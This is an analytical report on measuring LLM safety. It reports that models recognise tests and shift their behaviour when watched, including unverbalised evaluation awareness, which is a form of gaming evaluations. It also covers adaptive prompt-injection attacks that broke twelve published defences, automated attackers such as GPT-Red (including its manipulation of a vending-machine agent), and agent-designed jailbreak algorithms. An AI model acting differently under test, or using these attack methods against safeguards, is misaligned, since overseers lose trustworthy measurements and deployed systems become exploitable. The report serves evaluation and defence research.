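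Exposure to a test prompt can make a model look less safe. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes tests in which Llama 3.3 refused most rewordings of a published prompt but broke the rule about 85% of the time on the original. Qwen 3 had almost no violations on the rewordings and about 30% on the original. One possible cause is that the training data contained the prompt with a harmful answer, but the results alone can't confirm this. Most of the evidence, however, suggests that exposure makes safety scores too good. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models, and Angulo and colleagues argue that the truthful answer about direct contamination is often "unknown".

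### Can models tell that someone is testing them?

Training a model on text about what tests generally look like can also raise its safety scores. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) reports that three families of models scored as safer on five safety benchmarks after training on about 106 million tokens of text about seven typical features of evaluations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the models' responses did not mention a test. A search for leaked prompts would have found nothing wrong with that training data.

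Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model some conversations and ask which ones are tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance.

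Much of this ability came from recognizing format. On a second dataset, which included casually worded tests and real requests written in the style of a benchmark, the best score fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Reacting to format can still distort a safety score, because real attackers don't write like benchmark designers.

Another method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10% to 15% for such remarks in behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1% to 3% in earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic declined to publish full results for a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised them as tests (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly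 more of these remarks than in prior models but "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add a harmless kind of annotation more often when a task looked like a test. After they removed every detectable remark about testing from one model's reasoning, the model still added the annotations 7 points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

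Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check it for signs that the model recognizes a test. Nayan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity, and these separated tests from real use almost perfectly, with scores above 0.98. Scores stayed that high even after rewording that made the models' own answers worse than guessing. The models therefore contained the information, but they may not have used it when deciding whether to refuse.

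### Does recognising a test change the result?

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, on 55 prompts from FORTRESS, collecting 500 responses to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning mentioned a possible test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible test of its safety.

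An extreme request could make a model both suspect a test and refuse, so the last figure may overstate the effect of suspicion. Giving every prompt equal weight narrows the gap between no suspicion and suspicion of a safety test from 45 points to 35. The effect on the total score is smaller than either gap because the model usually didn't mention a test. The model refused 44.7% of the time overall, so even if suspicion caused the whole gap, it raised the overall refusal rate by about 10 points. The 55 prompts were also the ones that produced the most suspicion, so the effect on all of FORTRESS would probably be smaller. Zhuang and Aranguri inserted suspicious thoughts into the model's reasoning to test whether suspicion causes refusals, but they contradict themselves about whether the thoughts about safety tests raised or lowered refusals.

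Nayan and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They gave 35 open models 200 HarmBench requests, with and without added context. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response. But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. Test recognition can't explain both results. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more careful.

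Describing a situation as hypothetical had the opposite effect on some models and raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) also found that the effect varied by model. A model that suspects a test may behave well to pass it, or it may comply because it assumes nothing real is at stake. In the second case, the benchmark understates the model's safety.

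Other experiments disagree on whether recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found in 2026 that remarks about testing had little effect on open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a FAR.AI talk, describes a test in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. That test concerned the model's own misconduct, so it is weak evidence about resistance to jailbreaks.

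There is less research on prompt injection. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues tested six leading models on four benchmarks, including AgentDojo, in 4,608 runs. On every benchmark, the models identified more than half of the runs as evaluations when asked about their purpose. Explicitly telling the models that a run was a test lowered the attack success rate. Recognizing a test can therefore make an agent look more resistant than it is. But the experiment compared an obvious test with a less obvious one, and the gap between a test and real use could be larger or smaller.

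The measured average effects on refusals are mostly around 5 to 10 points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores. The effects are too small to explain the largest differences between developers, such as the 58-point gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4 on HarmBench, unless they are several times larger in some leading models than in the open models researchers have studied.

### Protecting a test without hiding it from everyone

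The simplest protection is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's designers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. But canaries depend on developers' cooperation, and they fail once someone copies the prompts without the string.

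Keeping the prompts private, as Gray Swan does, is a stronger protection but doesn't prevent every kind of contamination. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds and argue that a private test set prevents only the first, in which the test items themselves get into the training data. In the other four, a model learns from the sources behind the items, later events that reveal the answers, similar items, or material it finds during the test. Similar items matter most in jailbreak tests, because a filter that has learned the usual style of harmful requests will also do well on private requests in that style. Testing a closed model also means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, so they stay private only if the developer doesn't keep and study them.

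The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the test. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the flaws in the ten "political" requests only because the requests were public. Private test sets can contain the same mistakes, and readers have to trust the company that wrote the tests.

A good compromise is to write one large set of requests and split it at random into a public practice set and a hidden one. Outsiders can then check the public half for harmless or badly worded requests, and the hidden half will have about the same share of them. The random split also means that only chance can make one half harder than the other. If a model has an ASR of 10% on 200 practice requests and 20% on 200 hidden ones, the 95% interval for the gap is about 3 to 17 points, which is good evidence that exposure or tuning has improved the practice score. This method won't detect a defence that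 fits the style of both halves but fails on other requests, so testers also need some requests from other writers.

Replacing test prompts regularly limits the damage from leaks. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated most of this work in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They applied four existing attack methods to HarmBench's 200 requests, using four small open models, and kept the 500 resulting prompts that worked on the most models. On ten other models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests. The difference doesn't measure contamination, because the new prompts contain attacks and the researchers selected them for success.

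The researchers also built a second version that shared no prompts with the first, and the two versions put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models in the same order. A tester could therefore replace every prompt and get nearly the same ranking. But both versions used the same public HarmBench requests, so a model that had learned to recognise those requests could have an advantage on both. The strongest prompts also separated the models slightly less well than plain HarmBench did, because they broke nearly every model. The average ASR can also change between versions, so scores from different years aren't comparable unless testers run some of the same models on both versions.

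Contests are another source of new attacks. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024, and participants in the one that ended on November 27, 2026, made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Few other testers could afford to collect attacks on that scale. After retiring a test set, testers could publish it so that outsiders can check it, although some of the models may no longer be available by then.

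Whatever method testers use, they can state what they know about contamination. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short form to each score, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. They reviewed 41 documents from AI developers and researchers, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. The two people who classified the documents often disagreed, so the more detailed percentages are rough.

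A model can still recognise a secret prompt as a test if the prompt looks artificial. Testers can make prompts more realistic, for instance by basing them on actual conversations and removing benchmark formatting. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* proposes training models to help evaluators learn how the models behave in real use, and reports that this closed 70% to 100% of the gap between test and deployment behaviour in some of its experiments. For a closed model, only the developer can do that training or suppress the internal signs of recognition. Outside testers can still run the same requests in several formats and report how much the attack success rate changes.

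## Why do defences that pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt?

The tester fixes a static attack in advance, whereas an adaptive attack changes in response to the target or its defence. A static attack can still involve an AI model or several messages. Timm and colleagues, whose leaderboard for FAR.AI leaves out adaptive attacks, count a prompt as static if a model rewrote it once without seeing any of the target's responses. They also count a follow-up message as static if the tester chose its wording in advance.

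Attackers can also adapt to a defence before they send anything. If they know that a filter looks for certain phrases, they can avoid those phrases.

A fixed test contains only a sample of known attacks, so it can miss the one working attack that an attacker needs. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disguise a question to the detective-novel chatbot, and ten of them work. A test of 20 disguises picked at random has an 82% chance of missing all ten. A reader who keeps trying disguises will eventually find one that works, and will find it sooner if the chatbot's answers show which disguises came close.

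Write *r*(*a*) for the success rate of attack *a*, *K* for the attacks in the fixed test, and *A* for all the attacks available to the attacker. Then

average of *r*(*a*) over *K* ≤ highest *r*(*a*) in *K* ≤ highest *r*(*a*) in *A*

A fixed test usually measures the average on the left, while a persistent attacker moves towards the maximum on the right. Training a model on the attacks in *K* lowers the average but may leave the maximum unchanged.

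### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 existing defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Their attacks all follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the target's responses and uses the most promising prompts to write the next batch. The team built three automated versions of this loop and ran a contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

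| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check for tampering | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
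| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The static attacks in AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign, which made the problem look nearly solved.

The defences failed for different reasons. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching remind the model of the user's task, which doesn't help much when an injection is written to look like part of that task. The filters were trained to recognise suspicious text, but many of the successful injections looked ordinary. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The attack's success rate was 19 percentage points higher when the attacker knew this in advance.

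These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each defence with its own original tests. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attacker would need to break it. When attacking a filter, the attacker could see its confidence score, which a commercial service might not reveal.

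All three kinds of attack were tried on some of the contest's scenarios. The participants together broke all of these scenarios, the automated search broke 69%, and the static attack broke none. The automated search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find, but this doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker, because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program.

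### Is it adaptation or just more attempts?

An adaptive attacker usually makes many attempts, and repetition alone raises the success rate. In January 2025, staff at the US AI Safety Institute (a government body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) studied this for prompt injection against agents in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Repeating the same attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

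To isolate the effect of adaptation, a tester has to hold the number of attempts constant. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared two versions of an attacking model that had the same number of queries. One made independent attempts, while the other could read the target's responses and revise its attack. The version that could revise succeeded more often, especially when it had many queries, so adaptation adds something beyond repetition, at least for this attacker.

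### Do newer models hold up better?

Most of the 12 defences were add-ons or research methods from 2025 or earlier, and leading developers now train their models to resist prompt injection. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested several adaptive attackers against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The table gives the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. PIMiner and CtH are attackers that other researchers trained in advance. AutoPI, the attacker introduced in the paper, needs no training.

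| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's static attack | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| CtH | 84.1% | 5.2% |
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, refining one strong attack | 68.2% | 6.2% |

The static attack makes the two models look fairly similar. CtH breaks 84% of scenarios on one and 5% on the other. So a low static score can hide a very weak model, but it can also be roughly right. (The Haiku test used only 97 scenarios, of which the static attack broke four and AutoPI six.)

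Haiku's low rates could mean that it is robust or that the attackers were too weak. All three attackers in the table rely on open models with at most 35 billion parameters. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A stronger attacker might therefore do better against Haiku.

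Another kind of defence restricts what an agent can do, so that it matters less whether the model recognises an attack. Damianakis and Psounis resent injections that had worked on Qwen, unchanged, with three such defences in place, and between 2.6% and 8.3% still succeeded. AutoPI did not revise its attacks for the new defences, so this was also a static test, and the rates could be higher against an attacker who adapts. The defences also reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

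### Automated attackers in 2026

OpenAI built a much larger automated attacker, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. GPT-Red learned to attack by playing against other models. In each round it received a goal, such as stealing simulated private data, and could alter one item that the defending model would read, such as an email or a search result. It could practise on the defending model before submitting a final attack, and automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules. The training rewarded GPT-Red if its attack worked, and the defending model if it resisted the attack and finished the user's task. Wallace and colleagues say the training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent commercial models.

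OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the July announcement of this work, compares the system with people on scenarios from an earlier public contest. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

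The comparison seems to contradict the result of Nasr and colleagues' contest, in which people beat the search program. One explanation is that GPT-Red is a far stronger attacker than that 2025 program. The two human scores also seem to measure different things. The 100% includes every case in which anyone in the group succeeded, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe their human result as an average success rate. They add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

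GPT-Red writes attacks, but AI agents can also design the algorithms that produce them. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents, mostly running Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published attack algorithms and a program for scoring new ones. An agent proposed an algorithm, coded it, ran it and used the score to plan the next version, often for 100 rounds.

The researchers first attacked an open OpenAI filter that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agents' best algorithm got dangerous requests past the filter 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm. The test had only 40 requests, and the researchers picked the best of many versions by its score on those requests, so the 80% is probably a little high. A second run reached 75%, which suggests the improvement is real.

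They then tried the agents' algorithms on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm. The agents had developed them on unrelated models, without seeing this defence. The attacker's goal was easy, though, because the model only had to output a single word.

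These algorithms need access to a model's internals, so they threaten downloadable models more than commercial services. The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and Opus 4.6 did much worse when it started with only one published algorithm instead of the full library. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least survive this kind of automated search. That seems reasonable when the tester has access to the model's internals, since a defence that fails against recombined old ideas will not stop a skilled attacker with new ones.

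### What if the tester's tool also trained the defence?

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red's attacks, then used GPT-Red to test it. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which appear in the user's own message and try to override the developer's instructions, succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. One family of attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now works less than 10% of the time.

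GPT-5.6 did improve against GPT-Red, but it had trained against that attacker, so the 0.05% success rate is weak evidence of how it would fare against others. The rate is also per attempt. If every goal were equally hard and attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 5% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues kept some attacks out of GPT-5.6's training so that they could test it on them. They measured how often each of GPT-Red's indirect injections worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets out of training, along with every task in which an agent writes software. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6's average defence success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These attacks were indirect and partly chosen for their strength, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 0.05%,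 but they are a better guide to how GPT-5.6 handles attacks it hasn't been trained on.

Holding out some attacks only partly solves the problem, because GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the held-out ones. If it never learned to exploit some weakness, neither set will contain attacks on it. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on injections that people had written for the 2025 contest, and none worked. But those people wrote their injections against older models and didn't adapt them to GPT-5.6, so this was a static test.

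The order of training matters too. GPT-Red learned against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 was then trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender adapted last. GPT-Red can still revise an attack after seeing GPT-5.6 respond, but it succeeded less than 4% of the time in the contest scenarios. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, later versions of an attacker were generally better at breaking earlier versions of a defender, which suggests that a new attacker would succeed more often.

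OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent criminals from using it, so outsiders can't repeat these tests. They can test with their own attackers instead, which is a more useful check on the result because a separately built attacker is less likely to miss the same weaknesses.

### Thousands of attacks, but few techniques

If a defence learns from an automated attacker, the variety of the attacks matters as well as their number. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which university researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

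The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. Under the most successful attack on each, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

Those figures represent 19 and 11 tasks out of only 40. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +41 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried, which strengthens the case that the gap is real. Simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks against the original model, so the percentages describe known weak spots rather than typical use.

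The team says this happens because attack tools tend to reuse whatever works. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, so a tool can pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The resulting training data contains thousands of versions of a few techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from another team, which found that adding injections based on two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

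Wallace and colleagues saw the same problem in early versions of GPT-Red. When the attacker trained against a single defending model, it often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training against many models with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

AutoPI measures the variety of attacks by technique instead of wording, counting how many of 34 ways to construct an injection succeed at least once. With 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, refining one strong attack broke 67% of scenarios and succeeded with 20 techniques. Trying many techniques broke only 43% of scenarios but succeeded with 31 techniques. Refining one attack is better for measuring how often a determined attacker gets through, while trying many shows a developer more of what needs fixing. AutoPI's designers, Damianakis and Psounis, haven't yet trained a model on the results to check that it becomes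 safer.

An adaptive test can also be too lenient when its attacks lack variety. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could also use that technique, but its search didn't exploit it fully.

### Can anyone compare or repeat the results?

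An adaptive score depends on the attacker's skill and resources as well as the defence. If one laboratory reports an attack success rate of 5% and another reports 50%, the second may have tried harder. Testers can reduce this problem by stating what the attacker knew and what resources it used, but the number of attempts is a poor unit for comparing attackers because some attempts take far more computing than others. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that an attempt by AutoPI takes 0.6 seconds of computing on one graphics processor, compared with 14.5 seconds for PIMiner, including training. They therefore gave the attackers equal computing power on Qwen, which allowed PIMiner 32 attempts per scenario and the broader version of AutoPI 529.

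An attacker with a stated budget can still be unrealistic. AutoPI has access to the user's request to the agent and can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. Damianakis and Psounis say their figures favour the attacker and don't estimate the risk in everyday use.

Luck also affects the results. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes 28 experimental runs of an automated attacker against GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The outcomes varied eightfold with the random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. The seed had more effect than the algorithm's settings, so a comparison based on one run of each attacker could easily rank the wrong one first. Averaging several runs made the results more stable, but it also multiplies the computation required.

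Static tests avoid many of these problems because anyone can send the same prompts to every model. They work well as a minimum requirement. Timm and colleagues call their set of static attacks a "Minimal Standard" and plan to add adaptive ones in later versions. Passing either kind of test doesn't certify a model as secure because, as Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken.

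Publishing the attacks from an adaptive test lets other researchers check the scores, and Damianakis and Psounis have released theirs for this purpose. However, developers can also train on the published attacks. Once they do, the collection becomes another fixed test, and someone has to search for new attacks.

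## What does a red-teaming report establish, and what does it not?

Developers and governments use red teaming to prove that a system can fail, to discover kinds of failure that nobody had considered, and to measure how likely failure is. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming traditionally supplied qualitative information about weaknesses, and that testers increasingly use it to produce numbers. A team can prove that a system can fail and discover new kinds of failure, yet still publish a number that is a poor measure of how likely failure is.

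Suppose the publisher of the detective-novel chatbot hires three testers for a week. On Tuesday one of them asks for a seating plan of the novel's last dinner, and the chatbot leaves an empty chair for the character the police have taken away. This proves that the chatbot can leak an ending, and it reveals a disguise that wasn't on the publisher's list. The testers spend the rest of the week on seating plans. By Friday they have 90 leaks in 400 attempts, or 22.5%.

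That percentage correctly describes the week, but it doesn't estimate how often readers would succeed, because the testers chose most of their attempts after seeing what worked. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first kind of claim descriptive and the second inferential. Calling the chatbot "insecure" would be an evaluative claim, which also depends on how much a leaked ending matters.

A red team can prove that a model will produce harmful output with a single response, provided someone competent confirms that the response is harmful. The US Government Accountability Office could therefore show that four chatbots would produce a feasible attack plan without estimating how often they do so. To find a variety of failures, it helps to have testers with different backgrounds who are free to follow leads. That freedom interferes with measuring how often attacks succeed, which requires goals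 drawn from a stated distribution, a limit on effort, and a rule for counting successes that the testers chose in advance.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian institute AI4I, is an example of red teaming designed for measurement. The researchers ran four families of automated attack against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. A panel of five judge models reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four judges agreed that it was one. Using the same panel for all three models makes the comparison fairer. But because the panel reviewed only apparent successes, it could remove false alarms but not find jailbreaks that the earlier judging had missed.

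If several teams search separately, the overlap between their findings can also be used to estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another finds ten, with four in common. The second team has found a third of the first team's weaknesses. If it has also found a third of all weaknesses, the total is 30. The two teams have found 18 different weaknesses between them, so 12 remain unknown to both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate will usually be too low, because some weaknesses are easy for every team to find, which increases the overlap.

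According to Penligent, a security vendor, four private red-teaming organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for more than a month from June 3, 2026, using both human experts and automated methods. A reader would learn more about what remained undiscovered from the overlap between their findings than from the number of organisations.

### When nobody succeeds

Now suppose that the publisher's testers make 300 independent attempts and the chatbot leaks nothing. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

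(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of attempts like theirs would succeed, but they can't say that none would. If all *n* attempts fail and *n* is large, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*.

If readers try to get endings out of the chatbot 200,000 times a month, a 1% success rate would mean about 2,000 leaks a month. A test that found no leaks is compatible with that rate. A reader who makes 50 attempts could have up to a 39% chance of at least one success. To lower the upper limit to one leak a month, the testers would need about 600,000 attempts without a success.

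Even the 1% bound holds only if the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts are ten ideas, each tried in 30 wordings that succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made ten attempts, and the bound is 26%. The judge also has to notice every success. If it misses 23.6% of them, as FAR.AI's judge did, the bound on independent attempts rises from 1% to 1.3%.

A bigger limitation is that the bound applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. Three hundred failed attempts by people who know many jailbreaks but no biology are little evidence that the model would resist a biologist who can break a dangerous question into parts that look harmless. More attempts by the same testers could lower the bound, but it would still apply only to attackers like them.

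The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 1,000 hours without a discovery rules out rates higher than about one every 330 hours. Suppose the true rate is one every 2,000 hours. A 1,000-hour bounty would then find nothing 61% of the time, but 100,000 hours of similar effort after release would produce about 50 discoveries. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, other attackers can use it without searching for their own.

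OpenAI acknowledges in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It was writing about tests of the model's alignment (whether the model itself behaves as intended), but the same reasoning applies to jailbreaks.

A test that finds no jailbreaks is still informative, because many systems would have failed it. About 6% of FAR.AI's random combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, so 300 random draws would almost certainly have included at least one. Finding none in 300 draws therefore distinguishes a well-defended model from one like Grok 4.5, but it doesn't prove that the model has no universal jailbreaks.

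### What a reader needs to know

Most of these limits become visible only if the testers describe what they did. A reader needs answers to seven questions:

- How many hours did the testers work, and how many attempts did they make? Two days without a success rule out much less than two months.
- What skills did they have? Experience with jailbreaks and knowledge of a dangerous subject are different skills, and a team may have only one of them.
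- What access did they have? Testers who can see a filter's verdicts, or switch the filter off, should find weaknesses faster than outsiders. If even they fail, that is stronger evidence of security. If they succeed, the result is weaker evidence about ordinary attackers.
- Which safeguards were on, if any?
- Which version did they test? Developers often change a model or its filters between the test and the release.
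- When did they stop? They might have stopped at the first success, at a fixed time, or when the results looked good.
- What did the developer change afterwards, and did anyone test the repair with new attacks?

The rule for when to stop testing is easy to overlook, but it can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and a team stops at its first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts as the success rate. Sometimes the team succeeds early and reports 10% or 50%, so the average reported rate over many such tests is 4.7%.

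Stopping after a clean round has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer tests in rounds of 100 attempts, patches the model after any round with a success, and publishes the first round without one. If the patches do nothing and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, each round still has a 13% chance of being clean. The developer will need seven or eight rounds on average to get a clean one, and a reader who sees only that round will think the patches worked.

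OpenAI reported that it mitigated the four organisations' findings on GPT-5.6 before launch. Penligent points out that this covers the findings OpenAI received and reproduced, and doesn't rule out related variants. A developer can block a particular prompt in an afternoon, but fixing the weakness behind it may require new training.

### What the latest system cards disclose

A system card is a report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests that the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reproduces the highlights of its safety overview. In one, OpenAI says it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

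This sentence answers two of the seven questions by identifying the versions and describing a change that followed a failure. It gives the direction of the regression but not its size. Mowshowitz welcomes the plain reporting and says the change only partly mitigated the problem. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so its good results on tests that are recognisable as tests are somewhat less reassuring.

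The regression came eleven weeks after OpenAI reported a large improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September 3, has separate sections on static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns, and prompt injection. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer who assumed from these results that the next Astra would be at least as robust would have been too optimistic.

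The 91.5% may also make the newer model look more secure than it is, depending on where the test attacks came from. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models, which is a sensible way to catch old weaknesses that return. But if testers keep attacks because they worked on GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 is bound to do badly on the resulting set, and a new model could do better without being harder to break with new attacks.

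OpenAI's next card, in October, added results at different attack budgets. According to 鲍's Chinese news report on the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, GPT-6 Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget OpenAI tried. GPT-6 Sol also scored 97.13% on indirect prompt injection, though OpenAI had used GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) answers more of the seven questions. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, got access on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

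SecureBio tested one model with different safeguards. One variant had the full production safeguards, another lacked the separate biological classifiers, and a third also lacked the model's own biological safeguards. The production variants always refused requests for help with evading screening. The early variant without the classifiers rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested without them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

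Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem, because the classifiers masked it. Suppose the classifiers let through one harmful request in 100, and the model refuses 95% of those. Users then get answers to one harmful request in 2,000. If the model stops refusing, that rises to one in 100, 20 times as many. A team that sends 50 harmful requests to the finished product will probably get no answers in either case.

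It is less certain that the failure was fixed than that it existed. OpenAI knew which task had exposed the failure, and the updated variant then passed that task. The model may have regained a general tendency to refuse, or it may have learned to recognise requests of that kind. Testing it on new requests written by someone else would help show which explanation is right.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement of November 9, states that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A jailbreak result for Mythos is therefore weak evidence of how well Fable's extra safeguards work.

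Readers should also check what an outside tester tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists separate sections of the card on safeguards, prompt injection and testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's work appears in the chapter on alignment, so it mainly concerns how the model behaves of its own accord. The GPT-6 Astra card includes the institute's evaluations of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model. Neither set of evaluations tests resistance to jailbreaks, though a reader who sees only the institute's name might assume so.

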